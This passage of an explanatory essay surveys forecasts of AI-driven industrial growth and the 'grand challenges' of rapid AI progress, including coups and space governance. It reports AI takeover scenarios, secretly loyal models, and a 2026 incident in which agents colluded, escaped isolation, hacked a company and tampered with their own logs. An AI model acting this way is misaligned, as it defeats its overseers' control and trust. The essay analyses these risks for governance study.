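| 3 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |

The learning rate greatly affects the final speed but only moderately affects the total time, because the slow early doublings take up most of that time.

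Davidson and Hadshar's calculation reaches a doubling time of a few hours, even when costs take three doublings to halve, because it starts from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots at 100 watts each, which leaves room for a billionfold expansion. But the world already has many factories and power plants, and in a footnote they put the room for growth in world energy use at only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the rest of industry learns at the same rate, doubling times would bottom out at about two to five weeks. They flag the omission of other equipment as a big uncertainty.

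One commenter argued that superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would learn more from each robot it built. Davidson replied that this would probably be a one-time gain. If AI learns ten times as much per robot, it reaches monthly doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and the curve then continues at the old slope. At three doublings per halving, this would make the doubling time only about 2.2 times shorter at any given number of robots. The commenter answered that modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. Davidson conceded that AI might find similarly better ways to organise research, and that gradual gains could look like a permanently steeper curve.

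### An estimate from industry accounts

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, fills in what the manufacturing ratio leaves out. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, output has to satisfy

x = (M + D + gK)x

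Here x lists the output of about 400 industries, M gives the materials each uses up, and D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment. K gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The g that balances the equation, with no negative outputs, is the fastest rate at which the economy can copy itself. Binder then adds complications one at a time:

| Assumptions, added in turn | Doubling time, wartime shifts | Doubling time, machines never stop |
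|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction takes time | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

All this assumes 2017 technology. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers choose methods better suited to robots, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months, before accounting for any consumption.

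However, the annual figure applies to an economy that has already reorganised itself for growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double from today's starting point and another two to double again.

Binder's result is the best support for Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but it isn't fully independent. They thank him and a colleague for suggesting the manufacturing ratio, and both calculations use data from the same US agency.

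### Materials, energy and demand

Long construction times do not by themselves rule out short doubling times. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine typically needs over a decade of exploration and feasibility work, nearly two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson replied that if robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, builders can open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. His arithmetic is right, but each generation of mines has to serve an economy eight times the size of the one that starts building it. This is feasible mainly because mining is only about 1% of output. Building more mines at once also doesn't shorten the exploration.

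Davidson and Hadshar note that mineral shortages have never capped economic growth. A commenter answered that output has grown by four or five orders of magnitude in 10,000 years, so a shortage during the next three orders of magnitude would not be very surprising. Binder offers more useful estimates for individual metals. Over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would barely change the growth rate.

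Energy is a tighter limit. Binder calculates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil, and that burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power lengthens his estimated doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5. The solar figure allows for only four hours of battery storage, which he has since agreed is not enough. Solar panels also take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar-powered industry using today's panels could not double much faster than that. Better panels could shorten that time, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion* Binder also finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

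Averages across whole industries can hide smaller bottlenecks. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips would be the main one because they are complex to make and production is slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs. In his model, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only to 1.5 years, which supports him on cost. The model is much less informative about how quickly chip production could expand, and he admitted that a larger sector could hide a chip shortage.

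Davidson and Hadshar leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Binder argues that regulation would slow growth but not stop it, because places with strict rules would fall behind while more permissive ones profited. This is a reason to expect pressure on governments, but it does not show that all of them would give way. Grilo objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

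Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is at least three or four doublings. Weak demand is therefore unlikely to stop the early growth. A thousandfold expansion would need some other motive, such as an arms race.

### Robots in 2026

Robot production is growing much more slowly than in any of these forecasts, as we would expect while people still do most of the work. Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI found an average doubling time of about three years across five types of robot in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and annual output doubles only every eight years. Humanoid production doubles every six months, but from a base of 16,000, and most buyers want them for research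 or marketing.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so current supply allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they all go to humanoids. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise, and think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They mostly set aside robots building robots, so their figures describe how long it would take to start that feedback loop.

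Better AI is beginning to make robots more useful. Binder notes that language models can now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. These examples give his argument some support, but building a factory is much harder than assembling a box.

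### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

In the January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could win it even if they lose the race to human-level AI. The growth models give this some support, because a government that can hold down consumption can reinvest more. In Binder's example, two equal economies could each grow at 80% a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much. Construction speed also matters. Denain and Rivière find that new factories can take six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries, though this doesn't show that authoritarian states in general build faster.

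In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that democracies have a better chance of doing so. If economies grow faster as they get larger, he argues, a trading bloc that starts with more than half of world output can outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have more than half. He thinks this would most likely happen through them extending their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

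But they would have to stop their rivals from copying new technology, which Davidson says might be extremely hard. American AI companies would profit by selling their services to factories abroad, where most of the world's workers and machines are, so he expects most of the new robots to come from outside the United States. If those services were also sold to authoritarian states, a state with enough factories could win the industrial race without leading in AI.

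## The grand challenges, and whether they can wait for better AI

A century of technology in a decade would be hard to manage even if every invention were welcome, because people and institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a very different and much riskier course.

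If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up more than human thought does. In another version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The missile crisis is the most vivid part of the story but not the most realistic, because faster research would not make ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster. The crisis might still last 13 days, but the 17 years between Hiroshima and its start would shrink to about 20 months, leaving governments much less time to get used to nuclear weapons. In a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, MacAskill noted that nuclear arsenals grew very fast and then shrank slowly, plausibly because people had time to reason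 and talk to each other.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, but MacAskill himself expects progress to be too fast. He told Wiblin that economic growth of about 10% a year seemed good to him.

### What could go wrong, and what could go right

In the paper, a grand challenge is a development whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. MacAskill told Wiblin that a 0.1% change in the expected value of that life might count as significant. This is a low bar, so a problem can be on the list and still matter far less than AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten challenges without ranking them.

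AI takeover is the best known of the grand challenges. Developers currently correct AI systems when human evaluators notice bad behaviour. That stops working once evaluators can't understand what the systems are doing, and a system with its own goals could behave well in training and seize power later. OpenAI disclosed a much milder failure of control in July 2026. As Chan and colleagues recount, about 1,200 of its agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

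New weapons would be dangerous even if people kept control of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Even a defensive invention could lead to war, since a country with reliable missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Wiblin suggested that defences would improve too. MacAskill agreed that governments could direct AI researchers to work on defence first, but thought some technologies would still favour attackers. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses, which spread by themselves, while someone has to make and administer each dose of vaccine.

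Competition makes these dangers worse. Countries that skip safety precautions may grow faster, which puts pressure on more careful countries to skip them too. Blackmail also favours the reckless, because a group that cares about its members' lives can't credibly threaten to release a plague that might kill them. Companies and governments could also gradually hand so much work to AI that people end up with little influence, without anyone intending it.

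Some AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration. Companies have reasons to make AI companions seem to have feelings, and also to train them to deny having any, so a system's own reports are weak evidence of whether it has them. Political rights are especially difficult, since one vote per copy would give most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. AI agents also raise more ordinary questions, such as who is liable for the harm they cause.

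AI could make people better or worse at thinking about all of this. It could produce persuasive arguments for any falsehood, and people might respond by refusing to be persuaded of anything. But in one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to outperform the best human forecasters, and think people might trust it on more controversial questions if it has a strong record on ones they can check.

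Abundance is on the list because the world could fail to capture its benefits. A century of progress should more than double average incomes, but most of the gains could go to a few owners. Getting rich early could also make the world safer, because people tend to take fewer risks when they have more to lose. The list ends with unknown unknowns, because a similar list written in 1925 would have missed many of the twentieth century's biggest problems.

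### Seizing power and keeping it

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that check once it surpasses top experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only the leader. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival, and train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The head of an AI company could act more covertly, by replacing the staff with obedient AI and ordering it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until some of the models ran military systems. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and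 use it to design weapons or hack into the army's existing robots. The group might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, maintain security that even senior executives can't get around, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argue that some leaders won't try to seize power unless they see a clear opportunity.

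Wide access to AI has dangers of its own. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, hacking abilities like Mythos's will spread to competitors and eventually to open models, so smaller and smaller groups will be able to disrupt important digital systems. In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. So a human coup attempt could also make an AI takeover easier.

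A regime that took power this way might last indefinitely. The American founders made their constitution hard to change, but they died, and judges have reinterpreted it ever since. MacAskill told Wiblin that a regime could instead store its goals in an AI, keep many copies, correct any errors and let the AI settle disputes about what the rules mean. He and Moorhouse call this the lock-in of values. AI could also enforce a treaty forever, even if every party came to regret it.

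A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent without violence. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If one country got a few months ahead and built solar farms around the Sun, a rival could later match its technology and still have only a tiny fraction of its energy. Other star systems may also be easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could keep them.

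### The argument for waiting

Someone could accept all of this and still think that only alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out that argument themselves:

1. Many of the challenges will arise only after superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people.
2. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges won't matter.
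3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.
4. So work on everything except alignment can wait.

Forethought agrees that some of this work can wait for better AI. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. Work on nanotechnology and technologies for changing people's preferences can mostly wait too, though Forethought wants at least a few people to become experts in these fields.

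Coups are the clearest example of a challenge that can't wait for better AI. A president or chief executive already has a lot of power, so they could seize control with weaker AI than it would take for an AI to seize control on its own. An aligned superintelligence might then arrive too late to help, because it would belong to the people who had seized power. AI that can design pathogens or mass-produce propaganda could also arrive before AI that helps governments deal with either.

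Some opportunities to deal with a problem will close early, even if the problem itself arrives late. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years. New treaties and institutions take years to set up, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years.

Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if they reach superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything. The average outcome is the same, so this depends on diminishing returns. For illustration, suppose that value rises with the square root of a country's share:

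Guaranteed 20%: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

On that assumption, a country with a 20% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 4%, and a rival with an 80% chance should accept anything above 64%. That leaves 32% of everything to bargain over. But if both countries think they have an 80% chance, each will demand at least 64%, and no deal is possible.

Diminishing returns are also less certain for governments than for individuals. MacAskill cited estimates that the average American, on $60,000 a year, is already two-thirds of the way to the best possible life. But a government that mainly wants to dominate its rivals might prefer the gamble. The example also does not explain why the winner would keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this problem "very challenging" and suggest that AI could help solve it.

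Finally, they reply that early work can change who gets help from AI, and when. Civil servants in sensitive jobs often can't use the best models because of procurement and privacy rules. Fixing those rules now could bring AI advice into government months earlier, which would matter a lot when events are moving fast. Wiblin asked whether the best strategy was to hand all these problems to advanced AI as early as possible. MacAskill called this one of the main things to try, but doubted that AI companies would choose to spend much computing power on questions like space governance. So he partly accepts the plan to rely on AI, and much of what he proposes would help it work.

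Greg Colbourn raised the opposite objection in a forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. He thinks there is about a 90% chance that superintelligence would take over, and that nobody has shown it can be controlled. In his view, the other challenges are very unlikely to arise, and the world needs a moratorium, an option the paper never mentions. Moorhouse replied that the other challenges still matter to someone who expects takeover. Raising the probability of takeover from 1% to 60% makes preventing it 60 times as important, but everything else keeps about 40% of its importance (40 ÷ 99). This assumes that both kinds of work are equally neglected and equally likely to succeed.

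Colbourn answered that only a ban could prevent takeover, which would make the other work redundant, and Moorhouse accepted that this followed from Colbourn's view. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether anything short of a ban would help. MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, but says people who put the risk of takeover at 70% also support his agenda.

### Slowing down, or starting sooner

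Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals aim to improve decisions in general, which would help even with problems nobody has foreseen. They want better AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments, and clearer rules for how AI should behave, for instance when a president's order may violate the constitution. They also want AI researchers to organise and refuse to work for reckless companies or governments. Researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

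Another proposal is to agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Colbourn objected that it could be too late to act by the time anyone confirmed the sign. Whether the sign has appeared also depends on how the work is measured. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. But in August, AI did only 26% of research and development work with just high-level supervision.

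The United States and its allies could slow the explosion by building a large lead and using it to proceed carefully, while promising to share the benefits. Colbourn warned that rivals might sabotage the leader's AI, and Chan and colleagues also worried about pre-emptive attacks. Safety tests and welfare rules for AI could also slow the explosion, but countries without them would gain an advantage unless the rules were international.

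The most controversial suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it lasts longer and its fastest period is less extreme. If developers improved algorithms sooner, there would be less room for further improvement when AI took over the research. Colbourn called this "terrible and reckless", because nobody knows exactly when AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. It would probably also achieve little, because a year of algorithmic progress is worth less than one of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement that Davidson and Houlden expect to remain when AI takes over the research. In the forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, one of the two later wrote that people should not focus on speeding up frontier AI in general, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion.

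For space, they propose limiting claims on resources and requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Wiblin doubted that a country with a large lead would keep such promises. MacAskill replied that breaking an explicit agreement would make it easier for other countries to unite against the leader, and that voters in a democracy might object. He also pointed out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to try to rule the world. Wiblin noted that this would have taken far more violence than claiming empty space, and MacAskill admitted he had no great answers.

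On digital minds, they suggest letting sentient AI express its interests and refuse tasks for good reasons. Wiblin worried that research on this might lead nowhere, because nobody can tell whether an AI is conscious. MacAskill agreed that this question would probably stay unanswered, and said researchers should work on what to do without an answer. He does not expect better science to solve the problem, since people could easily learn how factory farms treat animals but mostly choose not to. He therefore wants early laws on AI to expire, so that AI's owners don't get a permanent advantage. But Wiblin pointed out that rewriting important rules every decade or two would also give aspiring autocrats regular opportunities. MacAskill accepted that delay could make things worse.

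### Which concerns Chan and colleagues share

Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also reject waiting. They argue that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish and would come too late if work began only after the dangerous abilities arrived. But they address fewer problems:

| Grand challenge | Why MacAskill and Moorhouse think it can't wait | Covered by Chan and colleagues |
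|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Arrives early | Yes |
| Destructive technologies | Arrive early | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Arrives early, and opportunities close | Yes |
| Damage to collective reasoning | Arrives early | Barely |
| Competitive pressures | Opportunities close | Yes |
| Lock-in of values | Opportunities close | No |
| Digital minds | Opportunities close | No |
| Space governance | Opportunities close | No |

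Davidson contributed to the 2026 paper, which may explain some of the overlap. The case for acting now on the three omitted problems depends on opportunities closing rather than on the danger arriving early.

Chan and colleagues' first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, a subject MacAskill and Moorhouse give much less attention. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and how people oversee it. Some companies already publish such figures voluntarily, but unevenly. Governments could also require independent tests before companies use new models internally, or place outside auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as American nuclear and bank regulators do. Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules make most sense for companies whose AI is best at AI research.

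Their second priority is the ability to slow or redirect an explosion. Governments could limit how fast AI capabilities may increase, work with data centres to prepare for pausing particular research, and develop ways to check that other countries keep their agreements. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. The third priority is adaptation, which includes emergency plans, medical defences against engineered diseases, and using AI to help governments respond faster and strengthen checks on their power.
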